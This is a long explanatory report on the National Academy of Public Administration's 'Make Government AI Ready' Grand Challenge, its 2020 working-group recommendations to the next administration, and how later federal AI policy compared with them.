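# "Make Government AI Ready": A Grand Challenge of the National Academy of Public Administration

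## How did preparing government for AI become a Grand Challenge, and what did "AI ready" mean?

"Make Government AI Ready" is one of twelve Grand Challenges in Public Administration, which the National Academy of Public Administration announced in November 2019 as a ten-year agenda for its field. Public administration means both the running of government agencies and programs and the university discipline that studies this work and trains people for it. The AI challenge concerns both, as the Academy asked how federal, state and local governments could use artificial intelligence (AI) while keeping the public's trust, and how schools could prepare the officials who would oversee it.

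### The Academy and its funding

The Academy (NAPA) is an independent nonprofit founded in 1967. Congress chartered it in 1984, and the U.S. Code's chapter *National Academy of Public Administration* lists "foreseeing and examining critical emerging issues in governance" among the Academy's purposes. The same chapter requires the Academy to study and report on any subject of government when the federal government asks, and the government pays the actual expense. The Academy advises the agencies it studies but has no authority over them.

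The Academy's standing rests on its Fellows, who numbered about 950 in 2019. They include former cabinet officers, members of Congress, governors and mayors, along with career administrators, scholars and business executives. Existing Fellows nominate candidates each spring and then vote, and a candidate needs 35 percent of the vote to be elected, according to the Academy's *Fellows Primer*. Fellows may also join any standing panel, a continuing group that follows one subject and develops projects on it. The *2023 Fellows Primer* (2023) lists six panels, of which the Standing Panel on Technology Leadership handles AI.

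Much of the Academy's money comes from clients. It provides the federal government with studies, advice and technical assistance, as R. Scott Fosler describes in his history of its first fifty years. Congress orders some of this work. The Academy's *Academy Assessment Directed by Congress in NDAA* describes one case, in which Congress used the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 to order an assessment of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, which then hired the Academy to do it. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *National Academy Of Public Administration* show revenue of $4.8 million for fiscal 2019, with 46 percent from fees for services and 54 percent from contributions, which on this tax form can include government grants. By fiscal 2023 revenue had reached $7.6 million, 90 percent of it from services. The Academy ended fiscal 2019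 with net assets of $1.5 million, so it had little of its own to spend on a decade-long agenda for every level of American government.

### From four gatherings to a list of twelve

The Academy traces the Grand Challenges to "Governing Across the Divide", a series of four gatherings in 2017. The Academy's *Governing Across the Divide* (2017) lists their topics as the changing role of the states, innovation in local services, the future of public service and citizenship, and resilient infrastructure. None of the gatherings was about AI. Teresa Gerton, then the Academy's president and chief executive, said in County News' *National academy seeks input on 'Grand Challenges'* that the Academy decided to find a new way to focus the field because of what it had learned about problem-solving in states and communities. She later credited Jack Knott, dean of the public policy school at the University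 of Southern California, with being the first to urge the Academy to create a Grand Challenges program.

The Academy previewed the initiative at its fall meeting on 1 November 2018 and launched it on 27 November. It asked practitioners, academics, students, interest groups and the general public what problems government at all levels must address over the next decade for American society to reach its full potential, and how public management must improve to make programs more effective and efficient. Anyone could submit ideas through a website until 30 April 2019.

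A steering committee of fourteen then analyzed the ideas and, asked for a list of seven to twelve challenges, chose twelve. Its members, whom Gerton thanked by name in the Academy's *2019 Academy Fall Meeting* (2019), included Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences; Donna Shalala, then a member of Congress; Marc Morial of the National Urban League; and the heads of the national associations of counties and of city managers. Four members were deans or professors at schools of public affairs, and none of the fourteen held a post in computing or AI. Tim Clark, a journalist on the committee, explained in Government Executive's *12 Big Problems That Government Urgently Needs to Address* that the members found they could not discuss how to organize government without also discussing what government should do. That helps explain why a public administration agenda included subjects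 as broad as AI and climate change.

How much the public influenced the choice of AI is harder to establish. Gerton had told County News that the Academy was bringing no "preconceived answers". At the unveiling, she wrote in Government Executive's *Addressing the Crisis in American Governance* that Fellows and the public had given significant input, but she did not say how many submissions there were or what the criteria were for selecting among them. Gerton herself was thinking about AI from the start. Her launch essay, *Help Tackle the Grand Challenges of Our Time*, published just as the call for ideas was opening, predicts that AI, robotics and internet-connected devices will "fundamentally alter how we work".

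The Academy announced the twelve Grand Challenges at its fall meeting in Arlington, Virginia, on 7 and 8 November 2019, a day after the date on its press release. *Grand Challenges in Public Administration* (2019), the official summary of the meeting, groups them into four focus areas: democracy, social and economic development, the environment, and "Managing Technological Changes". The AI challenge is last on the list and shares the technology heading with a challenge on data security and privacy.

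### The Academy's earlier work on AI

By then the Academy's technology panel had been working on AI for more than a year and a half. In early 2018 the Academy's Board asked the standing panels for activities that would reach the public, and the Standing Panel on Technology Leadership responded by forming a working group on AI and robotics. Fellows and outside specialists met on 6 March. Nine days later the panel's chair, Alan Shark, reported on the meeting in *Tackling AI and Robotics at NAPA* (2018). He wrote that the subject had become pressing because of better algorithms, faster computers, the ability to combine data from many kinds of source, and storage that can hold huge amounts of data and retrieve them in a fraction of a second. His examples were Siri, Alexa and television remotes that respond to speech.

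In his article, Shark raised administrators' concerns, including how an agency should account for a decision that rests on an algorithm and how it can tell whether its data are "good". He also asked how to prepare the government workforce and what AI might do to democracy. He took no side on jobs, noting that some economists predicted a major upheaval by 2050 while others expected new jobs to make up for most of the losses.

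The Academy's *AI and Its Impact on Public Administration* recounts that by spring the effort had divided into three groups, on the future of work, ethics and the public administration curriculum. The groups presented their papers at the *2018 Academy Fall Meeting* (2018), where the Academy also previewed the Grand Challenges. The Academy released the papers as a book on 18 April 2019, twelve days before the call for ideas closed, at a forum where Lynne Parker, the White House's assistant director for AI, gave the main address.

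In their forum slides, *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Public Administration*, Shrum, Regan and colleagues (2019) named accountability as the core ethical issue. They broke it into questions an official could ask about any system: whether she can understand and explain its results, whether she can oversee it effectively, and who is liable. They also addressed practical matters such as how often to audit a system for bias and what redress to offer people who believe it has treated them unfairly. For the schools, they proposed a six-unit course module that ran from the basics of AI to a research project.

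The aims of the AI challenge include work, ethics and curriculum, all of which the panel's book had covered. No document from the selection shows that the steering committee took them from the book, but the overlap is close, and the panel's Fellows belonged to the Academy, which ran the selection. Most likely, the Academy took a subject its own members were already pursuing and made it part of a national agenda.

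### "Myths and Realities": the AI session of November 2019

The same panel hosted the session on AI at the 2019 meeting, titled "AI and Government: Myths and Realities", with a joking subtitle about Alexa and Siri. Shark moderated. The speakers were James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute; Doug Robinson, who directed the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), whose members run state governments' computing; and Daniel Chenok of the IBM Center for The Business of Government. The official summary, which the accounting firm KPMG worked on with the Academy, does not identify which speaker made which remarks.

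According to that summary, the speakers considered China "way ahead" of the United States and welcomed President Trump's February 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI as important. They described machine learning as a good aid to decisions because it could find patterns and make predictions. Most governments, they said, were starting with robotic process automation (RPA), simpler software that takes over routine, repetitive office tasks. They also said the Bureau of Labor Statistics had built an algorithm to process basic information, which had taken up 80 percent of staff time, so its staff could now look into problematic patterns instead. Johnson County, Kansas, was using AI to find patterns in its data and design treatment plans to keep people from reoffending.

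The most concrete evidence came from NASCIO's 2019 survey, which found that about a quarter of the states were using AI products beyond the trial stage. When asked about obstacles, 45 percent of respondents named old IT infrastructure, 33 percent cultural concerns inside the organization, 27 percent a lack of staff skills and 24 percent data isolated in separate departments. Only 2 percent named a lack of executive support. Respondents saw the greatest opportunity in IT itself (19 percent), ahead of cybersecurity (15 percent) and transportation (14 percent), while 7 percent chose services to citizens, which the Academy would put first among its aims.

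The title of Hendler's talk, as listed in the Academy's meeting agenda, was sharper than anything in the summary. In it, he warned of "Little Oversight and Lots of Danger" as governments take up AI, and asked whether it was time to regulate. The summary lists ethics and bias, data quality, privacy and security as continuing concerns, and mentions the AI principles that the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group, had recommended that year. It contains no argument for or against regulation. The closest it comes is including "a framework for risk" and "policy" in a list of what states would need to make AI useful.

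AI also came up in the opening plenary, where panelists discussed a Carnegie Mellon University team's work with social workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on ways for AI to help prioritize cases. Clark reported that Ramayya Krishnan, a dean at the same university, warned about AI-doctored videos that show people saying things they never said.

### What the challenge statement contains

The National Academy of Public Administration set out the challenge in a page of text, *Make Government AI Ready*. It defines AI by its ability to do tasks that have traditionally needed human intelligence, such as analysis, decision support, visual perception and translation. The Academy wrote that American government was "at the very beginning of a long-term journey" with these tools.

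The Academy said AI can make agencies faster and more effective, save public money, reach conclusions more quickly than people can, change working life in the public sector, free time for an agency's core mission and allow more personalized services. It gave no figures or named cases for any of these expected benefits.

It then raised four concerns. Biased data will produce biased results. Security matters more than before, because an attacker who takes over an AI system could do great damage very quickly. Without transparency, the public may not understand how officials reached important decisions. Finally, governments may need to change how they budget for and buy technology to acquire these systems at a reasonable speed. This last concern is the most specific to public administration, since a private company can usually buy software without waiting for an appropriation.

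The Academy also wanted the federal government to support AI research and protect the country's technology from adversaries and competitors. It wanted governments at all levels to work together on public trust, training and ethics. It expected that far fewer public employees would do data entry and other repetitive work, so agencies would have to retrain people to manage and oversee AI systems. It also wanted schools of public administration to teach AI and data skills more deliberately.

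The statement ends with seven aims. The Academy undertook to work with others to determine how to:

1. improve public services with AI;
2. build a workforce that is ready for AI;
3. bring AI into the public administration curriculum;
4. raise awareness of the ethical issues and resolve them;
5. design governance across several levels that guards against unintended bias;
6. make the benefits of AI available to everyone;
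7. handle the questions AI raises between governments and between sectors.

The trade outlet MeriTalk reported the same seven at the time of the release. The Academy called them illustrative and left room for more.

The list of aims does not address all of the concerns. Bias has its own aim, and transparency fits under ethics, but no aim covers security or procurement, though the neighboring challenge on data did cover security. The statement also does not mention old IT infrastructure, the obstacle that state officials named most often.

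The Academy also did not define "AI ready". It came closest when it wrote that agencies would help government become ready by developing policies, systems and processes for using AI in decisions, in understanding what the public needs, in communication and in services. Readiness in this sense is a capacity of institutions, made up of trained people, workable rules and public trust, and an agency could have much of it while running few AI systems. The statement gives no way to measure that capacity, so nobody can say when a government has met the challenge, and the only deadline is the ten years that apply to all the Grand Challenges. NASCIO's figure for states with AI in use could have served as a rough baseline for adoption.

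The statement's examples reflect the technology of 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. They include chatbots that deal with citizens, RPA, cybersecurity monitoring, policy modeling, and tools that spot anomalies in databases or signs of waste and abuse, but no system that drafts documents, writes code or carries out a long task on its own. The statement's concerns are less dated than its examples, and the Academy's *Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Municipal Economies*, the overview of a later study for Google, repeats all four almost word for word.

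### What the Academy promised to do next

Gerton told the meeting that the challenges did not belong to the Academy alone. She said its role was to coordinate and convene, and to inspire action, improve understanding, connect the people involved and drive change. She described success after ten years in broad terms, saying that better management of data, privacy and technology would "enhance our welfare".

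In the short term, the Academy would match each standing panel with a Grand Challenge, and Fellows could choose challenges to work on and join the related panel. The Standing Panel on Technology Leadership, which had produced the 2019 book, was the obvious match for AI. The Academy would also change its internal operations to accept philanthropic money and write material based on the challenges for the 2020 presidential election.

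## What did the 2020 working group tell the next administration to do?

The Academy set up the Election 2020 Project to advise whoever won that year's presidential election, and formed working groups of Fellows around the Grand Challenges. It asked each group for at least one paper on near-term actions for the administration in 2021. MeriTalk reported that the project began on 23 June 2020 and that the Academy planned to release a paper every Wednesday that summer. The Academy wrote on its project page that the COVID-19 pandemic and the Black Lives Matter movement had made it necessary to act immediately.

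The AI group released the Academy's *Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda for 2021* (2020) on 25 August. The paper has nineteen pages before an appendix on the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computing research. The recommendations fill about five of those pages. The rest explain AI and survey what the Trump White House, six federal departments and agencies, and the states were doing with it. Shark, Bergrud and colleagues (2020) introduced the paper online in *Election 2020*, alongside a one-page version.

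### The six Fellows

The National Academy of Public Administration later included the 2020 agenda in a collected volume that opens with the Academy's *Protecting Elections and Enhancing Participation* (2020). The working group members' biographies follow the text. Alan Shark, the chair, led the Public Technology Institute, which works with local governments, and taught at George Mason University. Erik Bergrud, an administrator at Park University in Missouri, had been president of the American Society for Public Administration. Kaye Husbands Fealing, an economist, chaired the public policy school at Georgia Tech and had been a program director at NSF. James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer, had managed research programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Theresa Pardo directed the Center for Technology in Government at the University at Albany. Doug Robinson, who headed NASCIO,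 the association of state CIOs, had worked on information technology for Kentucky's state government.

Shark, Hendler and Robinson had all taken part in the AI session at the Academy's 2019 meeting. The group was strong on research and on state and local computing, but no member's biography lists a career in federal purchasing, budgeting or personnel. Several members' organizations appear in the recommendations. The group proposed the American Society for Public Administration's code as a model for federal ethics, training developed with a computing society in which Hendler held a senior post, and help for states based on figures from NASCIO. It did not explain why it preferred these organizations to others.

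### Trust and ethics

The first theme was trustworthy AI, which the group described in terms of reliability and explainability. It wrote that if the public did not trust the technology, people might reject useful products and government decisions might lose legitimacy. It then listed ten questions for policymakers, including whether an agency may ever use a system it cannot explain to make decisions that significantly affect people.

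The working group recommended a "single, authoritative, and recognized federal entity" that would study AI's long-range social, cultural and political effects. Companies and government bodies could go to it for guidance and solutions, or propose problems for it to work on. The group did not say whether it meant a new agency or an office inside an existing one, what the entity would cost, or whether anyone would have to follow its guidance.

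The working group also wanted the government to use NSF's AI Institutes, a program of research centers, to connect research with public policy. According to the appendix, NSF hoped to fund an institute in every state at $20 million each, or about $1 billion in total.

On ethics, the group made four recommendations:

- show a government-wide commitment to ethical principles, such as those in the American Society for Public Administration's code;
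- work with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, on AI ethics training;
- require every department and agency to implement an ethical framework, such as the one the Defense Department adopted in February 2020;
- impose a moratorium on facial recognition and do research on eliminating racial bias in AI.

The Defense Department's framework has five principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Requiring agencies to adopt something similar is a clear instruction that a president could give by executive order. But the group had already observed that ethical frameworks were plentiful and that developers rarely applied them. It also found "little guidance" on how to design governance that would put them into practice. Its recommendation includes no compliance test, no reporting duty and no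 consequence for an agency that adopts the principles but changes nothing.

### The moratorium on facial recognition

The most drastic recommendation, the moratorium, takes up a single bullet point. Read literally, it would stop employees from unlocking their phones with their faces. The group did not say whether it would cover only federal agencies or also police departments, states and companies. It also did not say how long the moratorium would last or what evidence would end it.

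A likely source is a statement in the group's reference list. On 30 June 2020 the US Technology Policy Committee of ACM (2020) called for an immediate suspension of private and governmental facial recognition wherever people could reasonably foresee harm to established human and legal rights. The committee had concluded that the technology too often produced results with clear ethnic, racial and gender bias. Hendler, who chaired the committee, said in a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *ACM's U.S. policy committee pushes for facial recognition suspension* that the technology had "many benign uses and a bright future" but was not yet reliably free enough of bias. ACM's proposed suspension therefore did not cover harmless uses, a limit the Academy's group left out.

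Utah was exploring facial recognition to catch fraud by comparing new driver's licenses with old ones, according to NASCIO's *Delivering on Digital Government* (2019). The state's chief information officer also thought it might help police find abducted children. A moratorium that covered the states would have ended such projects, a drawback the working group did not discuss.

### Help for state and local governments

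The third theme was cooperation between levels of government. The group recommended an interagency and intergovernmental mechanism to write a comprehensive AI strategy. The strategy would cover sharing good practice in governing AI, using AI for cybersecurity, encouraging adoption through federal program money, and filling gaps in the workforce. As an example of encouraging adoption, the group suggested AI that detects fraud in federally funded benefits, citing recent false claims for unemployment insurance.

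To support the strategy, the group gave three figures from "a recent survey of state CIOs", which it did not name or list in its references. The figures match a survey that NASCIO ran in August 2019 with the Center for Digital Government and support from IBM. The adoption figures given at the Academy's 2019 meeting came from the same survey. Officials from 45 states responded, mostly CIOs and their deputies, but also chief technology officers and some agency heads.

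The full results put the group's figures in context:

| What the group cited | What else the survey found |
|---|---|
| 72% had no policy on the responsible use of AI | 9% had one and 19% were developing one |
| 78% chose cybersecurity as an area where AI could make the most measurable improvement | Respondents could choose several areas; 75% chose fraud, waste and abuse, and 72% digital services for citizens |
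| 27% named a lack of staff skills as a barrier | Old IT infrastructure and cultural concerns both ranked higher |

The first figure is the strongest support for the group's case, since most states had no rules that federal advice would displace. The cybersecurity figure gives less reason to put that use ahead of others, because fraud detection was only three points behind. The group called outdated infrastructure the most difficult barrier for states, but skills were the only barrier it recommended acting on.

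In NASCIO's survey, 71 percent of respondents said states should lead on AI policy, with the federal government involved. The Academy's group did not mention this result or say who would lead its mechanism. In the same survey, 32 percent said departments in their state were deploying AI without the central IT office, so federal advice sent to state CIOs might never reach those projects.

The group also asked the government to support and fund S. 3901, a bill that senators had introduced on 4 June 2020. Under the bill, NSF would run a scholarship program to recruit and train AI professionals for federal, state, local and tribal governments, according to the official summary, GovInfo's *AI Scholarship-for-Service Act* (2020). This was the only pending bill that the group endorsed.

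### Research and the workforce

The group recommended increasing federal spending on unclassified AI research by at least 50 percent, but gave no base year or deadline. This is the only numerical target in its recommendations. The group noted that such spending grew by more than 40 percent between 2015 and 2018. At that pace, spending would have risen 50 percent in under four years without any new government action.

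Others were asking for more at the time. President Trump's fiscal 2021 budget called for doubling non-defense AI research by 2022, according to the *First Quarter Recommendations* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise on AI and defense. NSCAI's recommendations, as republished by StratML, a website that collects organizations' plans, called for doubling that spending at once, to $2 billion for fiscal 2021. The comparison is not exact, because unclassified research includes some defense work. But the 2020 agenda's appendix mentions a budget request that would raise NSF's AI spending by 74 percent, from $500 million to $868 million. An official who took the group's figure as a goal could have asked for less than the White House already had.

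The other three recommendations on research were to increase public access to federal data, ensure "the protection of privacy at the individual level" and "remove biases from programming". In the text leading up to them, the group had asked only for research into how AI could work without giving up privacy and into ways of removing bias. An agency can fund research on bias, but no one can remove bias from a system simply by ordering it. The phrase about programming also conflicts with the group's own explanation that biased results come from biased data. Even if the code has no faults, a system can treat people unfairly because of the records it learned from.

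The group recommended direct funding to build AI skills in the federal workforce, including money to train faculty, researchers and graduate students. It also asked for studies of how many AI researchers the country needed. It wanted agencies to draw on expertise from many disciplines, and called for policies and incentives for research teams that included economists, linguists, philosophers and psychologists as well as engineers.

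These proposals mostly concern people who develop AI. The Academy's challenge had also covered the clerks and managers whose work AI would change. The working group agreed that senior public managers would need new skills and knowledge, but it proposed no retraining program for them or anyone else already in government.

### What an official could have acted on

The agenda contains fifteen recommendations if the intergovernmental strategy counts as one. They differ greatly in how much they would have left for an incoming official to work out:

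| What the official would have to do | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Start work with the instruction as written | Require ethical frameworks in agencies; develop ethics training with ACM; use NSF's institutes to produce guidance; commission workforce studies |
| First settle the scope, powers or cost | Create the federal entity; impose the moratorium; set up the intergovernmental strategy; raise research spending by 50%; fund AI skills; create incentives for mixed teams |
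| Find a method, since the group named only a goal | Show a commitment to ethics; open more federal data; protect individual privacy; remove bias; draw on expertise from many disciplines |

The boldest ideas are in the middle row. They could have been useful to a new administration, but its staff would have had to do most of the design. Other working groups in the same project made more specific proposals. The group on data security and privacy, of which Hendler was also a member, asked for two presidential commissions, with members appointed within 30 days and a 60-day plan of work. In November the group on the public service added a draft executive order to its paper (National Academy of Public Administration, 2020). The AI group set no deadlines and drafted no orders, although it had been asked for near-term actions.

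The recommendations also don't address every part of the challenge. The group repeated the Academy's concern about budgeting and procurement and asked how agencies could keep procurement transparent if they used AI in it, but it made no recommendation on either point. This is the most surprising omission, because buying technology is a routine part of public administration and Fellows could have offered practical advice on it.

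The National Academy of Public Administration had warned that an attacker might take over a government's AI system. The AI group addressed this concern only in part, by recommending the use of AI to detect attacks on other systems. It made no separate recommendation on the public administration curriculum, one of the seven aims, and it covered another, better public services, only through examples such as fraud detection. The AI group may have left some of these matters to the data security group, which recommended faster modernization of federal IT.

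### How the Academy promoted the agenda

The National Academy of Public Administration (2020) announced the complete series of papers on 29 October, five days before the election, and said that nearly 100 Fellows had contributed. It made AI its theme for November. Three members of the working group appeared on its podcast that month:

- Shark discussed technology in state and local government and what an AI-ready government would be, in *Using Technology at Different Levels of Government with Alan Shark* (2020).
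- Robinson talked about the obstacles states faced and the role of AI in law enforcement, in *Harnessing AI for State Governance with Doug Robinson* (2020).
- Husbands Fealing covered education, equal access to AI, and facial recognition's effects on minority communities, in *Preparing the AI Workforce of the Future with Kaye Husbands Fealing* (2020).

The other three members answered written questions based largely on the challenge's aims, and the Academy published their answers on 30 November as its *Virtual Roundtable on Making Government AI Ready* (2020). Bergrud restated the ethics recommendations and pointed out that most public employees have no degree in public administration, so changing that curriculum would reach only some of them. Pardo stressed that readiness varies widely among large federal agencies, states and small counties. She said students needed to understand where bias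 comes from and what officials can do about it, but did not need to build AI.

Hendler was more skeptical of the questions. Asked how to develop an AI-ready workforce, he replied that it was "unclear" to him that "we need to do very much", because most employees would get AI through software they already used. Exactly two years before the release of ChatGPT, he expected AI to be less disruptive than people thought. He also doubted that bias in AI needed its own system of governance, since people are biased too.

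Hendler's comments conflict less than they seem to with the workforce theme of the paper he had put his name to, because that theme mainly concerned researchers and he was talking about ordinary users. He still wanted future administrators to learn the limits of AI, because he thought the greatest danger was that people would trust it too much. He also expected AI to need regulation eventually, as medicine and food do, and gave facial recognition in law enforcement as an example of the harm it could do without rules.

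In December, after Joe Biden won the election, Shark addressed the incoming administration in *Artificial Intelligence in Government and the Presidential Transition* (Nextgov, 2020). He first advised it to build on Trump's executive order of February 2019, which had told agencies to invest in AI research, open up data and computing resources, remove barriers to innovation, train workers and promote American AI abroad. He then restated the five themes and called trust especially critical. He expected career managers to carry technology work from one administration to the next, as they had before.

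His article did not mention the moratorium on facial recognition, and neither did MeriTalk's list of the group's recommendations, published the week after their release. The Academy also left it out of *Thoughts from Our Fellows* (2021), which misdated the August paper to November 2020. *Managing Technological Changes* (2021), an Academy staff paper, listed a dozen cities that had banned police from using facial recognition but did not mention that the Academy's own Fellows had proposed a moratorium.

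Shark's article, the Academy's 2021 summary and the staff paper all condense the recommendations in nearly the same words, and the staff paper links to the one-page version of the agenda. Someone therefore probably left out the moratorium when shortening the paper in 2020. There is no sign that the group withdrew it, but an official who read only the summaries would not have known about it.

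## Did the federal government do what the working group recommended?

In *Managing Technological Changes* (2021), the staff of the National Academy of Public Administration compared the working groups' recommendations with what governments had done since. They wrote that two federal actions on AI "follow the recommendations" on a federal entity, ethical frameworks and partnerships between levels of government. The first was Executive Order 13960, which President Trump issued in December 2020 to promote trustworthy AI in federal agencies. The second was the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which the Commerce Department established in September 2021 to advise the White House on matters such as civil rights, trustworthiness and American competitiveness.

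The evidence for the claim is strongest on ethics. The order gave agencies a common set of principles for designing, buying and using AI, which is close to what the group had asked for when it cited the Defense Department's principles as a model.

The staff's case is much weaker on the federal entity. A committee that advises the White House is not a place where companies and agencies can go for guidance and solutions. The group had asked for a "single, authoritative, and recognized" entity, but the staff hid this gap by paraphrasing the request as "a federal entity". On partnerships, the staff did not explain how an order to federal agencies or a committee advising the president would help states and cities.

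On the workforce, the order told the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to list the government's rotational programs, which let employees work for a time in another post, and to determine how these could increase the number of staff with AI expertise. The staff gave the order too little credit when they conceded that it mentions an AI-ready workforce only briefly and "does not order specific action". OPM had done both tasks by July 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In December 2023, GAO had found that agencies still had work to do on such requirements.

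### Agreement is not influence

Even where a federal policy matches a recommendation, the working group may not have influenced it. Executive Order 13960 built on Trump's order of February 2019, which came nine months before the Academy announced its challenge. NAIAC is based on the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The staff may have written "follow" without meaning to claim influence, since elsewhere in the same paper they wrote that federal cybersecurity measures "align" with the Academy's advice or touch on it.

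Searches for the 2020 agenda's title found no federal document that cites it. They led to the Academy's pages, an article by the group's chair in Nextgov, a report by MeriTalk and a list of publications at Georgia Tech, where one of the six Fellows worked. The searches could have missed a citation in a hearing record or an agency's files, and officials sometimes use advice without crediting it. The agenda could therefore have shaped federal policy, but any claim that it did still needs evidence.

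The working group made no recommendation on how agencies should buy AI, yet this became one of the busiest areas of federal AI policy. Congress passed a law in October 2022 on AI training for the officials who handle purchasing, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued memoranda on buying AI in 2024 and 2025. Federal officials evidently had their own reasons to act on AI, and they probably had them on ethics and training too, so the working group's recommendations may not have prompted what they did in those areas.

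The table compares the main recommendations with federal action. Its information on government-wide rules comes largely from GAO's review of requirements in force in July 2025.

| Recommendation | Federal action | Match |
|---|---|---|
| One authoritative entity for trustworthy AI | Several bodies share the work; the center that tests AI models concentrates on national security | Weak |
| Ethical frameworks in every agency | Common principles since 2020, with further rules from OMB | Close |
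| Moratorium on facial recognition | No government-wide moratorium | None |
| Removal of bias | Rules for "unbiased" AI models, aimed at ideology | Same word, different aim |
| AI strategy with states and localities | No government-wide duty to write one | None |
| At least 50% more unclassified AI research | A duty to prioritize research, with no set amount | Unclear |
| Money for AI skills in the federal workforce | Training and scholarship programs | Partial |
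| AI Scholarship-for-Service bill | A federal scholarship program of the same kind | Close |

### Who is the federal authority on trustworthy AI?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards, is the closest match to the proposed entity. By law it must maintain a risk management framework for trustworthy AI, which organizations can use to find and reduce the risks of their systems. NIST's *Super intelligence*, a web page updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework and a proposed version for critical infrastructure. NIST offers some of the guidance the group wanted, but it was already working on AI standards when the group wrote.

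NIST also houses a center that tests the most advanced AI models. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, Lutnick made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI and developing good practices. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened or missing safeguards so its staff could see what the models could do.

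The center partly matches what the group had in mind, because it gives companies a single office to turn to. But its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in May 2026, concern national security. So does the task force through which it works with other agencies, which had more than ten members that month, according to NIST. The center does not focus on the social and political effects that the group stressed, so its work would be little help to an official who wanted to know whether an algorithm treats benefit applicants fairly.

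The center has also had trouble becoming authoritative. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. One director lost the job within days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. This is a serious failing for a body meant to earn public trust, because outsiders cannot learn from unpublished evaluations.

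In September the center changed its name again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) described the new term as the government's preferred one in official documents.

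Control of CAISSI was moving toward the White House at about the same time. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that three senior CAISSI officials would transfer there and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Both could be right, but the working group wanted an authority that the public would recognize and trust, and independence matters more for that purpose.

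The government has also kept part of its approach to testing secret. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The federal government also has no single authority for AI. GAO counted ten executive branch groups that oversee federal AI or advise on it, including the White House science office, NAIAC and the Select Committee on AI, which has coordinated research since 2018. The working group described that committee in its paper but still saw a need for one recognized entity.

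### Rules for agencies' own use of AI

The group's clearest recommendation was to require every department to implement an ethical framework. Executive Order 13960 did much of this within four months and was still in force during GAO's review. Later events support the group's remark that developers rarely put ethical frameworks into practice.

In Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked how far agencies had carried out Executive Order 13960, the February 2019 order and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Using public sources, they could verify the implementation of less than 40 percent of the requirements. Of the agencies they examined, 88 percent had not provided plans identifying their authority to regulate AI. Roughly half or more had not filed the inventory of AI uses that Executive Order 13960 required.

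Some agencies may have complied without publishing proof, which the 40 percent figure would not count. But the inventories were supposed to be public, and without the missing ones, outsiders could not see which systems the principles applied to. The researchers blamed a lack of leadership and capacity. In a later review, summarized in Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, they still saw a need for senior officials to make agencies comply consistently.

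The rules have changed twice since then. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained more than 100 requirements for agencies, and OMB followed it with two memoranda in 2024, one on using AI and one on buying it. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. That April OMB replaced both memoranda:

- **M-25-21**, on use, requires agencies to set policies for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Agencies must also have a chief AI officer, and they had until 30 September 2025 to publish an AI strategy.
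- **M-25-22**, on purchasing, is meant to help agencies acquire AI responsibly. Agencies had to apply its rules to contracts from 30 September 2025.

Under the April guidance, agencies must also adopt minimum risk-management practices for "high-impact" AI, according to Software Improvement Group, a software company. This goes further than the working group's recommendation to adopt principles, because it requires specific practices for specific systems.

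GAO counted 94 current requirements that applied across government or affected all of it, drawn from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. This count doesn't measure how many agencies fulfill the requirements, so it can't be compared with Stanford's 40 percent to show progress. In an earlier audit, in December 2023, GAO had made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about carrying out AI requirements. GAO's follow-up found that by July 2025 three agencies had implemented four of the recommendations, and the other sixteen had implemented none.

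Federal policy has moved furthest from the group's intent on bias. The Fellows wanted to remove racial, misogynistic and homophobic biases that AI systems pick up from the past. In July 2025 Trump issued an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires the AI models agencies buy to put truthfulness and ideological neutrality first. It also required OMB to write guidance on "unbiased AI principles". A model could pass a test of ideological neutrality and still give Black applicants worse results, so compliance with the order would not show that agencies had done what the group asked.

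### Facial recognition

The federal government did not adopt the moratorium on facial recognition. GAO's summary of the 94 requirements includes no ban or pause on it, and GAO elsewhere lists it among everyday uses of AI, along with video games and spam filters. GAO looked only at government-wide requirements, so its count would not include a restriction within a single department.

The working group wanted agencies to stop using facial recognition while they researched racial bias. The closest federal safeguard is the general rule for high-impact AI, which requires agencies to manage the risks of facial recognition systems in that category but lets them keep using those systems.

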